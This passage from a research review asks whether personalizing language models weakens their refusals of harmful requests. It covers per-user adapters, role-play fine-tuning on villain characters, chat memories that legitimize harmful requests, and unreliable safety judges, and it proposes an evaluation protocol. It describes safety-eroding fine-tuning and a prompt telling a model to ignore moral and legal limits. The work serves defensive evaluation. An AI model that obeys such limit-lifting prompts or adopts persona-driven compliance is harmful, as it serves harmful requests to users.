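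Other work on personal reward models also mainly measures how well they match users' preferences. Ma and colleagues had annotators rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of the responses in their benchmark, but only to check the data. The benchmark score is the share of pairs in which a reward model picks the response that suits the user. Poddar and colleagues measured the accuracy of their language reward models and trained steered policies only in simulated robot and navigation tasks. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compares methods by the accuracy of predicted preferences and the win rate of steered responses. In that comparison, a separate model per user needed 25 times as much data as the paper's own method, which shares structure between users. Most real systems will probably share structure too, so the safety of their personal reward models will depend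 heavily on the shared part.

Limiting users to certain kinds of preference does not protect safety unless something else enforces the safety rules during training. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for "bounded personalization", in which style, level of detail and assumed expertise may vary between users while safety rules stay the same for everyone. It tests no models. The simulated users in P-SOUPS have only these permitted kinds of preference, and their individual models still lost ten points on safety.

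A shared safety model could do that, provided its training data cover safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a proof that if all users prefer safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour, a reward model trained on their pooled choices will learn to prefer it as well. The pooled P-SOUPS model does not contradict this result, because the preferences in P-SOUPS are about expertise, information and style. The obvious next step is to add the two rewards together:

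r_total = r_u + ω·r_safe

where ω sets the weight of the safety score. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* warns that ω needs careful tuning, especially when the two scores have different scales. Personal reward models make this harder because, as Poddar and colleagues found, scores learned for different users can differ greatly in scale. Suppose the safety model scores a refusal 3 points above a harmful answer and ω is 1. If one user's model puts the harmful answer 2 points ahead, the refusal still wins by 1. If another user's model ranks everything in the same order but with scores ten times as large, the harmful answer wins by 17.

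Poddar and colleagues reduce the scale problem by replacing each raw score with the probability that the user would prefer the response to others, which always lies between 0 and 1. A developer can also avoid adding scores by using the shared model to discard unsafe responses before the personal model ranks the rest. One good candidate for the shared model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which got 96.7% on the safety test of Malik and colleagues, where the model has to find the one correct response among four.

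Such a filter is easy to add to best-of-N sampling, where a reward model already scores every candidate. PPO trains the personal preferences into the language model's weights, so the filter would have to check every reply the model generates after training.

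## Refusal tests of models tuned to one character or one user

No published study appears to have trained per-user adapters on real people's data, from LaMP or elsewhere, and then measured how often the adapted models refuse harmful requests. Nine searches of the main preprint server for machine learning, eight of them limited to papers from 2025 or later, found none. These searches could have missed an older study or one published only on a company's website.

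Several teams have come close to testing refusals in models tuned to one user. Dong and colleagues trained one reward model per user and tested its safety, but reward models output scores instead of replies. Choudhari and Singh measured refusals after training on real messages, but each of their models served a whole company. Sui and colleagues trained OPPU adapters to study the adapters' weights and had most of what a refusal test needs, but they did not start from a safety-trained model.

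The closest published evidence comes from role-play. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to talk like one character, and counted refusals before and after the training.

### Ninety-five characters

The characters come from RoleBench, a role-play benchmark with 100 characters (95 English and 5 Chinese) and about 168,000 examples, an average of about 1,700 per character. A language model wrote the answers in each character's voice. Zhao and colleagues used the English characters, who include Po from *Kung Fu Panda*.

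Before training, the model refused 98.46% of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. After training, the 95 copies refused 74.78% on average. The role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32. It averages two ROUGE-L scores, one for general instructions and one for questions about the character's own life and knowledge.

GPT-4o judged each reply only on whether it explicitly rejected the request, yes or no, so the drop in refusals does not mean an equal rise in harmful compliance. In one example from another test set, someone asks what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink. The original model warned that it could kill her, which is safe but not a rejection. The model trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, treated the question as a joke and boasted about his own drinking. A judge that looks only for explicit rejection could count both replies as failures.

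The loss still seems serious when compared with the effect of prompting. Zhao and colleagues gave the model, before any fine-tuning, a prompt that described a character and told it to ignore moral and legal limits. Its refusal rate on the BeaverTails test set fell from 91.4% to 63.3%. Full fine-tuning on ten of the characters, without that instruction, lowered the rate to 69.3%.

### Villains and other characters

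For closer study, the team sorted the characters into positive, negative and hard to classify, then drew four, four and two at random. The refusal rates after training varied widely:

| Character | Refusal rate after training | Share of training data flagged as risky |
|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, a murderer in horror films | 23.5% | 40.4% |
| Gaston | 44.7% | 41.3% |
| Stephen Hawking, the physicist | 88.9% | 19.7% |
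| Queen Catherine, a wise ruler | 94.0% | 27.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the more villainous the character, the more refusals the model loses. They also admit that some of their classifications may be wrong, and ten characters are a small sample. Some of the differences between characters may be due to chance. *Fine-tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 study, found that five models differed in harmfulness even after similar training on the same data. Chance could explain the gap between Hawking and Queen Catherine, but it is unlikely to explain the 70-point gap between Queen Catherine and Krueger.

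Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, suggest a mechanism that could explain the results for villains. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Such training strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature by hand gave previously well-behaved models misalignment rates of up to 62%. Unlike most people's product reviews, a villain's lines are full of sarcasm and threats, so training on those lines could have a similar effect.

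### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

The average for all 95 characters probably comes from full fine-tuning, since it is close to the ten-character AdvBench average for full fine-tuning (76.40%) and well below the one for LoRA (87.75%). The LoRA runs, which the paper reports in an appendix, are a better guide to per-user adapters.

Like OPPU, they adapted the query and value matrices, but they used rank 32 instead of 8 and ten times OPPU's learning rate. They trained for one pass over the data. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, averaged over ten characters and three test sets. The last column is for SaRFT, the team's repair method.

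| Starting model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.1% | 91.4% | 85.7% | 97.0% |

LoRA lowered each model's refusal score by 11 to 12 points. Full fine-tuning lowered it far more on Llama, slightly more on Qwen and less on Gemma, so training fewer weights did not reliably preserve refusals. LoRA gave better role-play scores than full fine-tuning on all three models (27.6 compared with 26.6 on Llama).

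After LoRA, Llama refused 73% of jailbreak prompts, down from 79%, while Qwen's refusal rate rose from 46% to 52%. Some of the jailbreaks hide the request in a code that the model has to decipher. Zhao and colleagues suspect that role-play training made the models worse at this, which may be one reason for such rises.

### How SaRFT restores refusals

SaRFT (Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning) looks for the training examples most likely to weaken refusals and limits how much the model changes on them.

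To find them, it uses the untrained model with two different prompts. One prompt describes the character, and the other adds the instruction to ignore moral and legal limits. For a training question x with answer y, the method computes

s_role = log [π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π_role(y|x) is the probability of the answer with the character prompt, π_unsafe(y|x) is its probability with the unsafe prompt, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability with neither. SaRFT flags the example if s_unsafe is larger. Both scores have the same denominator, so the rule amounts to flagging an answer that the unsafe prompt makes more likely than the character prompt does. For Gaston, the flagged answers were the more abrasive and exaggerated ones. For Hawking, they were the answers that sounded least like him.

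Training then minimizes

L = L_CE + λ·L_KL

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on all examples. L_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on the flagged examples have moved from those of the original model. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

With LoRA, SaRFT recovered about nine tenths of the lost refusals and kept 80% to 86% of the gain in role-play. With full fine-tuning, it recovered 56% to 82% of the lost refusals, depending on the model. Safe LoRA, the projection method of Hsu and colleagues, hardly helped on Llama (84.9%, compared with 83.3% without it). SEAL, which uses outside safety data to rank the training examples, matched SaRFT's refusals on Llama but kept less than half of the role-play gain.

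In full fine-tuning on Llama, about 70% of SaRFT's benefit came from holding the model near its original behaviour on some of the data, regardless of which examples were selected. Refusals recovered from 73.0% to 82.9% when Zhao and colleagues applied L_KL to a random selection of the same size, and to 87.1% with SaRFT's own selection. This is useful for per-user adapters, because the selection rule would have little text to use in film tags of one or two tokens, while a random selection needs no character description and no harmful examples.

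The values of λ also help to show which characters' training did the damage. In the LoRA runs on Llama, λ was 1 for Freddy Krueger and Gaston, 0.5 for the antihero Deadpool and for Dr. Frank-N-Furter of *The Rocky Horror Picture Show*, 0.25 for Hawking and 0 for the other five characters. At 0, SaRFT is the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The ten SaRFT models refused 97.62% of AdvBench requests on average, so the five with a λ of 0 must have averaged at least 95.2%, even if the other five refused everything. Ordinary LoRA averaged 87.75% over all ten characters, so the five with a positive λ must have averaged 80.3% or less without SaRFT.

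Apart from random differences between runs, ordinary LoRA lowered the AdvBench scores of the five milder characters by about three points at most. The scores of the other five, four villains and Hawking, fell by at least 18 points.

### How far characters resemble ordinary users

If most people are more like D'Artagnan, one of the five milder characters, than like Freddy Krueger, these results suggest small losses for most users and large ones for a few, so an average over users would be a poor summary. Hawking's result is a reason not to guess who those few are, since nothing in his description suggests a risk.

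Per-user adapters may well weaken refusals less than character tuning does. RoleBench trains the model to play someone else, and its standard prompt tells the model never to reveal that it is an AI. An OPPU adapter for headlines or film tags leaves the model as an assistant doing a task for the user. OPPU also trains more lightly, and its average histories for film tags and product ratings are shorter than RoleBench's roughly 1,700 examples per character.

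The source of the training text may also matter. Vetter and colleagues found that training on documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but that training on synthetic instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. RoleBench consists of synthetic pairs. People wrote LaMP's answers, but most of its tasks present them as responses to instructions, so it falls between the two. This evidence is only suggestive, because emergent misalignment is a different failure from answering harmful requests.

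Other differences suggest the opposite. Zhao and colleagues trained each character directly on a safety-trained model, while OPPU's shared round could weaken refusals before the private round starts. PROPER's learning rates are two to three times those of the character LoRAs. Some real users also write like villains. A tweet adapter for someone who posts mostly insults trains the model to write as that person, which is close to role-play.

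### Harmless memories in the prompt

Many assistants add notes from past conversations to the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these notes weaken refusals. The paper shares several authors with *Beware of Your Po!*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The PS-Bench benchmark uses long chat histories of ten invented people, with ordinary content such as hobbies, work and plans. The researchers put 750 harmful requests to five models, with and without three retrieved memories, using five memory systems. An automatic classifier counted a reply as harmful only if it accepted the request and gave details that someone could act on, which is a stricter measure than counting every reply that isn't a refusal. The classifier agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 replies.

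| Model | Harmful compliance without memories | With memories, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Compliance with harmful requests rose in all 25 combinations. The team attributes this to intent legitimation, where a harmless memory makes a harmful request look justified. In one example, a user's memories mention hiking, and the model treats a harmful request as a question about campfires.

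Two further experiments support this explanation. When the team added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble, harmful compliance rose mainly for requests on related subjects, and the average barely moved in some set-ups (from 28.6% to 29.2% for GPT-4o with one memory system). The content of the memories therefore matters as well as their number. In Qwen3-8B, the internal activations for harmful requests lay close together without memories and moved towards those for harmless requests when the team added memories.

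Harmful compliance rose with the amount of personal information. With GPT-4o-mini and one memory system, it was 25.1% with one memory, 28.1% with three and 31.2% with ten. Adding a description of the user to the three memories raised it from 28.1% to 33.6%. This increase was especially large for requests about self-harm and medical advice.

The effect of memories also differed between users. The team had a language model write nearly 2,000 additional harmful requests, each tailored to one person's life. For Deborah, who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant for comfort, memories raised Qwen3-235B's harmful compliance from 15.8% to 37.1%. For Evan, whose chats were mostly about daily routine, it rose from 6.6% to 13.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to Deborah's emotional dependence. But each person had a different set of requests, and the rates already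 differed before any memories were added, so some of the gap may come from the requests.

The team's remedy uses a model to pick out memories that might make a request seem legitimate, then inserts a reminder not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered harmful compliance from 28.7% to 19.6% in one memory system, below the 23.1% without any memories. In another system, compliance fell from 29.7% to only 24.1%, and the score for answering questions about the user's past dropped from 30.0 to 21.2. Nothing comparable exists for an adapter, because a developer can't search four million weights for a sign of money trouble the way they can search a list of memories.

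### Telling the model who the user is

Personal information in a prompt can also make a model safer. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) gave models the prompt "You are a helpful assistant. I am" followed by one of 31 identities, such as a Hindu, a lesbian or a senior citizen. They then put two sets of unsafe requests to the models.

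GPT-3.5 gave safer answers with every user identity than with none. Results for other models varied, but identifying the user as "a minor" typically made answers safer, while "a non-binary person" tended to make them less safe. Extra caution could also lead a model to object to a harmless question. In one example, a model told that the user was Muslim objected to a school maths problem about buying and renovating a house, on the ground that reselling houses for profit is unethical.

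To summarize how unevenly a model treats different users, the team used a standard deviation:

PB = √( E_u [ ‖f(u) − μ‖² ] )

where f(u) is the model's score for identity u and μ is the average over all identities. For two users with safety scores of 62 and 85, μ is 73.5 and PB is 11.5. These two scores are real. Llama-3.1-8B produced them for "Hispanic" and "Caucasian" when the prompt said that it must tailor its answers to the user's background. With the plainer prompt, the PB for safety over all 31 identities was 1.34, and with the tailoring instruction it was 5.41.

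That instruction may help explain why PS-Bench and the identity study point in different directions. The judge is an unlikely reason, because both teams used a classifier from the same project, Do-Not-Answer. A bare statement such as "I am a teenager" gives the model a reason to be careful, while a memory about hiking can suggest an innocent motive for a particular request. PS-Bench's prompt also invites the model to use memories and personality details in its answer. Models seem more at risk when they have to use personal information than when they merely have it.

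Vijjini and colleagues also found that Llama-2-70B often became safer when told who the user was, but less safe for most identities when told to be that kind of person. This supports the view that tests on character-tuned models overstate the risk of tuning to ordinary users, since RoleBench trains the model to be the character. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models prompted to play a persona at first followed more harmful requests and also refused more harmless ones. As the conversation went on, their refusals of unsafe requests moved back towards those of the model without a persona. It is unknown whether the effects of an adapter fade in the same way.

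### Adapters combined with history and profiles

OPPU scores best on film tags when the prompt includes a written profile and a retrieved item. A refusal test of the adapter alone would leave out both of these, which PS-Bench suggests are risky.

LaMP's prompts are probably less dangerous than chat memories. A profile that names only a favourite film tag doesn't suggest a reason for requesting a scam email. But the retriever might respond to such a request by returning descriptions of films about con artists. Product reviews and tweets can also mention illness, debt or loneliness, the kind of detail that raised compliance in PS-Bench.

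Training the adapter on prompts that include past items may also teach the model to rely on the history when deciding what to write, and so strengthen intent legitimation. It is equally possible that the effect is limited to film tagging, since a harmful request looks very different from the training prompts. No published experiment has compared an adapter, retrieved history and both together on the same harmful requests, so it is not known whether their effects add up.

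Wang and colleagues' Meta-LoRA method combines an adapter with a written description of the user. They write in their appendix that the model must keep to its safety constraints even when the description suggests otherwise, and that applications should be able to fall back on the model without personalization. The fallback is easy to build with LoRA, because an operator can switch an adapter off for a single request. But it protects refusals only if a part of the system that the adapter has not changed recognizes the request as harmful.

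## Why refusal scores of fine-tuned models can mislead

Nearly all refusal and compliance rates for fine-tuned models come from automated scoring with a list of refusal phrases, a safety classifier or another language model. An adapter trained on tags or star ratings can produce replies that none of these methods scores reliably, such as a single word.

### Accuracy and safety in the same models

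In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada criticize researchers in this field for choosing training settings almost arbitrarily, whereas a developer would pick the settings that made the model best at its task. The team therefore trained mostly on tasks with checkable answers and measured accuracy and safety on the same models.

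They fine-tuned the chat versions of four models, Llama with one and eight billion weights and Qwen with four and eight billion. The training data were Alpaca and four sets of questions, covering school maths (GSM8K), science with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each pair of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, with rank 16 or 64, on either the query and value matrices or all linear layers. They saved the model after each of five passes over the data and tested the resulting 400 models on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the replies as safe or unsafe.

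Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two training passes and then fell. By the last pass, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Qwen-4B, which gave unsafe replies to 27% of prompts at the start, had improved. Only Llama-1B was worse on average. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so the models a developer would choose were often not the least safe ones. The team does not know why safety recovers.

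OPPU's learning rate is a twentieth of the one in these experiments, so each pass changes the model much less. Its two or three passes may therefore not be the worst point to stop, even though these experiments seem to suggest it.

### One-letter replies

After training on ARC or BoolQ, the Qwen models' harmfulness scores fluctuated far more than after training on the other datasets. The team read the replies and found that models trained to answer with one letter or word were answering the safety questions the same way. For example, when a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ was asked for a guide to cleaning up after a murder, it replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe.

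That reply would not help anyone destroy evidence. BoolQ's prompts tell the model to answer True or False, but the murder request did not, so the model had carried the habit of answering that way beyond the task. The team attributes Llama Guard's label to the fact that a detailed criminal request followed by a one-word reply is unlike the examples Meta trained it on.

The effect on the scores can be large. The most accurate Qwen-4B model trained on ARC got an unsafe label on 48.7% of its replies, up from 27.0% before training. For Qwen-8B the figure rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. These models answered 87% and 91% of the ARC questions correctly, so the training would have looked successful to a developer. Some of the new unsafe labels may be correct, but the total doesn't show how many. Across the Qwen-4B models, harmfulness scores rose with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under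 a language model (here GPT-2). Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard labels replies as unsafe when the problem is actually a lack of capability.

A low unsafe share may be just as uninformative. Qwen-4B's fell to 5.2% after fine-tuning on BoolQ, but this would not show that the model is safer if it now answers "TRUE" or "FALSE" to most requests.

Other judges have similar problems. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that three language models labelled about 23%, 16% and 11% of the same replies unsafe. In 134 of the 246 disagreements the researchers examined, only the strictest judge had labelled the reply unsafe, often when it was a borderline explanation or an ambiguous short answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels. The judges' accuracy often fell to nearly chance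 level on replies unlike those their makers had tested them on, although most of those replies came from jailbreak attacks rather than fine-tuning.

One remedy is to check that a reply makes sense before counting it as harmful. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), a person read 101 replies from a model whose internal features the researchers had altered. The replies labelled unsafe and incoherent were gibberish, while those labelled unsafe but coherent were mostly real compliance.

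LaMP's classification answers are just as short, averaging one or two tokens, and the shared training round that Tan and colleagues use for OPPU has more examples of each task than the 2,201 in ARC's training set. A model trained to tag films could therefore respond to a refusal test with film tags and get an alarming score. This is an inference from the ARC and BoolQ results, and OPPU's low learning rate may keep the model from answering other prompts in the format it was trained on. The Llama-8B model's score also rose only from 5.1% to 6.5% after training on ARC.

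Training a model on headlines and titles could cause a different problem. The model might answer a request for a scam email with a headline about a scam. A perplexity check would not catch this, because the headline is fluent text.

### Safe LoRA's scores

The same error can make a repair method look better than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA, a projection method. The table compares the most accurate ordinary LoRA model with the most accurate Safe LoRA model.

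| Model and training data | Accuracy, LoRA | Unsafe replies, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Unsafe replies, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 55.4% | 10.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 72.8% | 8.5% | 79.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 86.9% | 48.7% | 85.9% | 5.8% |

Safe LoRA lowered the Llama models' accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. The loss was much larger when the team picked the safest Safe LoRA model instead of the most accurate one. Llama-8B then got 49.7% of the maths questions right, compared with 45.9% before any training, so it had lost most of what it had learned. Because the team picked that version for its low harmfulness score, the score probably also makes it look slightly safer than it is.

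Safe LoRA had mixed results on the Qwen models. It improved both measures on maths but worsened both for Qwen-8B on Science10k. Much of the improvement on ARC, from 48.7% to 5.8%, may have come from Llama Guard having fewer one-letter replies to mislabel rather than from restored refusals, because the team found that Safe LoRA also reduced incoherence on ARC and BoolQ.

### Refusing and being harmless

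A refusal rate and a harmfulness rate measure different things, even when the replies are coherent and the judge is accurate. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults for a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. A Llama model replied with a vague prediction about the economy, and a Mistral model wrote a list of crude insults. The refusal judge counted both as fulfilling the request, but a tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1 gave the Llama reply 0.04 and the Mistral reply 0.90.

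A response can also contain a refusal phrase and still be unsafe. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-8B's response to the murder request began with a refusal but went on to give tips on cleaning and disposing of clothing. A search for refusal phrases would count this as a refusal, but Llama Guard classified it as unsafe.

Safe replies that contain no refusal phrase are common enough to affect results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, scored 91,090 replies with both a search for refusal phrases and Llama Guard. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, and in 92% of those the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) gives an extreme example, a drug-research agent that refused only 8.7% of harmful requests but had an attack success rate of 1.3%.

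Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a chat model, which declines 95 in standard words and answers five with harmful content. Every counting method gives a harmful compliance rate of 5%. The tester then adds an adapter trained on film tags and sends the same requests again. The invented numbers below show how many of the new replies each method would count as harmful compliance. A refusal judge counts any attempt to fulfil the request, while a harm judge counts only unsafe content.

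| Reply | Number | Keyword match | Refusal judge | Accurate harm judge | Harm judge that mislabels 12 film tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal in unusual words | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A film tag and nothing else | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Harmless attempt at the request | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Refusal phrase, then harmful content | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
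| Harmful compliance rate | | 55% | 30% | 18% | 30% |

Harmful replies rose from 5 to 18, which is bad, but a paper that used keyword matching would report 55. The refusal judge and the faulty harm judge both give a score of 30%, but they disagree about 24 of the replies. The refusal judge's score also doesn't show that only 50 of the 70 replies that do not comply are refusals. In the other 20, the model no longer responds to the request at all.

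Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to 1,040 replies from two Llama chat models under a jailbreak attack, and one of the researchers labelled all the replies by hand. The researcher judged 48 replies harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a similar number, 58, but only 13 of them were among the 48. Many of the others were refusals that mentioned bombs. Keyword matching found 41 of the 48 but also flagged 27 other replies, while Llama Guard 3 found 45 and also flagged 20 others.

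The harmful rate also depends on the scoring rule. When a judge model graded those replies from 1 to 5, counting grades of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the worst grade gave 1.3%. Qi and colleagues counted only the worst grade in their fine-tuning experiments, so a looser rule would have given higher rates both before and after training. The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports harmful rates between 13.3% and 37.5% for the same model, DeepSeek V3, across 12 versions of the instructions.

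*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that unsafe-content and refusal scores moved together closely once training changed both of them enough, but agreed only weakly in groups of runs where each score varied by about one percentage point. This is a reason to trust a large drop in refusals under almost any judge, but to doubt a difference of two or three points between adapters. Small models are less predictable. As Llama-1B was trained on Alpaca, it often complied with more requests while its harmfulness score fell.

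### Choosing the prompts

The 1,840 prompts in the Canadian study come from four sets, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues also scored each set separately. After training on school maths, Llama-8B scored well below its original harmfulness on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests in 44 categories. It scored above its original level on 500 requests that GPT-4o had picked out from a larger collection as clearly malicious. A team that used only one of these two sets would have reported that maths training made the model either safer or more dangerous, depending on the set.

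SORRY-Bench includes requests for unqualified medical advice and for political persuasion, and people disagree about whether a model should refuse them. The maths training may have made the model more likely to refuse such requests and less likely to refuse plainly criminal ones, though the scores alone aren't enough to prove this.

The mix of topics in a prompt set also affects the overall refusal score. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, combined two public sets into 876 harmful prompts, of which 112 asked for copyrighted material. The compliance rate for these was 45.9%, higher than for any other category. The same models would look safer on a set without them. Such a set would probably also suit a study of per-user adapters better, since reproducing copyrighted text such as song lyrics is not the main concern there.

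### Temperature and random seeds

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Training also has random elements, such as the order of the examples, and these depend on a starting number called the seed.

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary between training runs and between repeated tests of the same model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on two general instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds, and tested the models on SORRY-Bench. After four passes over one dataset with the same settings, the Llama models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests at a temperature of 0.7, a gap of about 40 of the 440 prompts. Testing one model five times also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning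 than before. One Llama model scolded the user for a racist request on one try and wrote the abuse on another.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average harmfulness in every comparison, but the ranges overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. It made no clear difference to the Mistral models. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions. If the team used those, the models' high harmfulness scores are partly due to missing safety training. The differences between seeds would still be a reason to train more than once.

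Larsen found similar instability in chat models without any fine-tuning. Over five tries per prompt, the label for Llama 3.1 8B changed between refusal, partial answer and compliance on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of this instability comes from the judge, whose inconsistent labelling caused at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. Compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent, so a higher temperature doesn't always make a model look more dangerous.

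Many of these changes cancel out in an average over hundreds of prompts, but they matter more when a researcher compares two users' adapters. If Anna's adapter scores nine points worse than Ben's, the cause may be Anna's film tags or the random seed. Retraining Anna's adapter with other seeds would help to separate the effect of the tags from that of the seed.

Fine-tuning a model through a company's service adds another unknown. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and on average it became safer than the original, the reverse of what Qi and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. According to the service's log, OpenAI checked each new model against its usage policies before releasing it, and there may be other safeguards that customers can't see. The fine-tuned model refused more often, but some of the replies it gave were worse, including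 a death threat aimed at a voter, which the original model had not produced in the same tests.

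## A refusal evaluation for per-user adapters

A team that has trained per-user adapters on LaMP already has most of what a refusal test needs, including the adapters, the shared base model and the hardware to run both. Separate teams have already used most parts of such a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) comes closest to a complete protocol. Kaplan fine-tuned two small chat models with LoRA on medical advice and raised the share of subtly harmful answers in steps from none to all. After each step, Kaplan measured how often the models refused harmful requests, accepted human oversight and declined extra resources for themselves.

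The table outlines a test for per-user adapters. The middle column lists published precedents, and the right column lists proposals that nobody appears to have tried.

| Part of the test | Precedent | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before and after training | Zhao and colleagues, with 95 characters | A further measurement between the shared round and the private one |
| Control adapter | Kaplan's reference model, trained only on correct advice | A control trained on many users' histories |
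| History in the prompt | Guo and colleagues' PS-Bench, with chat memories | History combined with an adapter |
| Harmless look-alikes | XSTest | XSTest for each user's adapter |
| Two judges and a coherence check | *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* | A search for stray film tags and star ratings |
| Separate results | Zhao and colleagues, for ten characters | Results for every user, corrected for the number of users |

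### Three measurements and a control adapter

The starting model has to be safety-trained, because a model that has only been pretrained rarely refuses, which leaves little refusal behavior to lose. A team could set a minimum in advance, for example that the model must refuse 90% of the harmful prompts before any further training, and choose another model if it falls short. The team then measures refusals before further training, after the shared task round, and after adding each user's private adapter.

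A control adapter helps separate the effect of one person's data from the effect of further training. It has the same rank, learning rate and number of training steps as a private adapter, but its examples come from many people's histories. Kaplan's reference model, which was trained on correct medical advice, had the same purpose. It refused 79% of harmful requests, compared with 87% before the training. This drop may be chance, since there were only 35 harmful prompts, but if the models trained on bad advice had been compared only with the original model, all of it would have been attributed to the bad advice.

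If R₀ is the starting model's refusal rate, R_s the shared model's, R_c the average of the control adapters and R_u the rate for user u, the total change splits up as follows:

R_u − R₀ = (R_s − R₀) + (R_c − R_s) + (R_u − R_c)

Suppose these rates are 98%, 94%, 91% and, for Anna's adapter, 85%. Anna's model has lost 13 points, four of them in the shared round, which affects every user. It would have lost about three more with any further training on film tags. The remaining six come from Anna's own data or from chance. A team that only compared the model with and without the private adapter would report a loss of nine points, omitting the four from the shared round.

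About ten control adapters, trained with different seeds and different mixtures of users, would show how much refusal rates vary by chance. If the controls' rates run from 88% to 94%, a user's adapter at 89% is within the normal range. The controls should also vary in their number of training steps, since a person with 900 reviews gets many more steps than one with 50. All the models should run on the same server, because Kaplan's measurements of the same unmodified model differed by up to three points between server instances.

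To test the effect of retrieved history, the team runs the shared model with and without each user's adapter, and runs both versions with and without retrieved items in the prompt. If the adapter alone lowers the refusal rate by nine points, the history alone by five, and both together by 20, the combination lowers it by six points more than the two separate effects added together. The retriever should choose items by their similarity to the harmful request, as it does in the product. Full reviews or film descriptions may be riskier than a one-line profile, since in PS-Bench the system that stores abstract summaries raised harmful compliance least on four of the five models.

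Some designs require changes to the evaluation. MTA has no shared round, so the tester takes the middle measurement after MTA merges the anchors' adapters. P2P and LINEUP compute part of the correction from the request, so the tester has to run the whole system on every harmful prompt.

If the starting model can reason before it answers, the team should test it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on data in which three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning on, the model chose the unselfish answer about as often as the reference model, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. Because the training data was deliberately harmful, we can't use these figures to predict the effect of training on film tags. But they show that a change in the weights can be invisible in the answers until someone turns reasoning off to save money.

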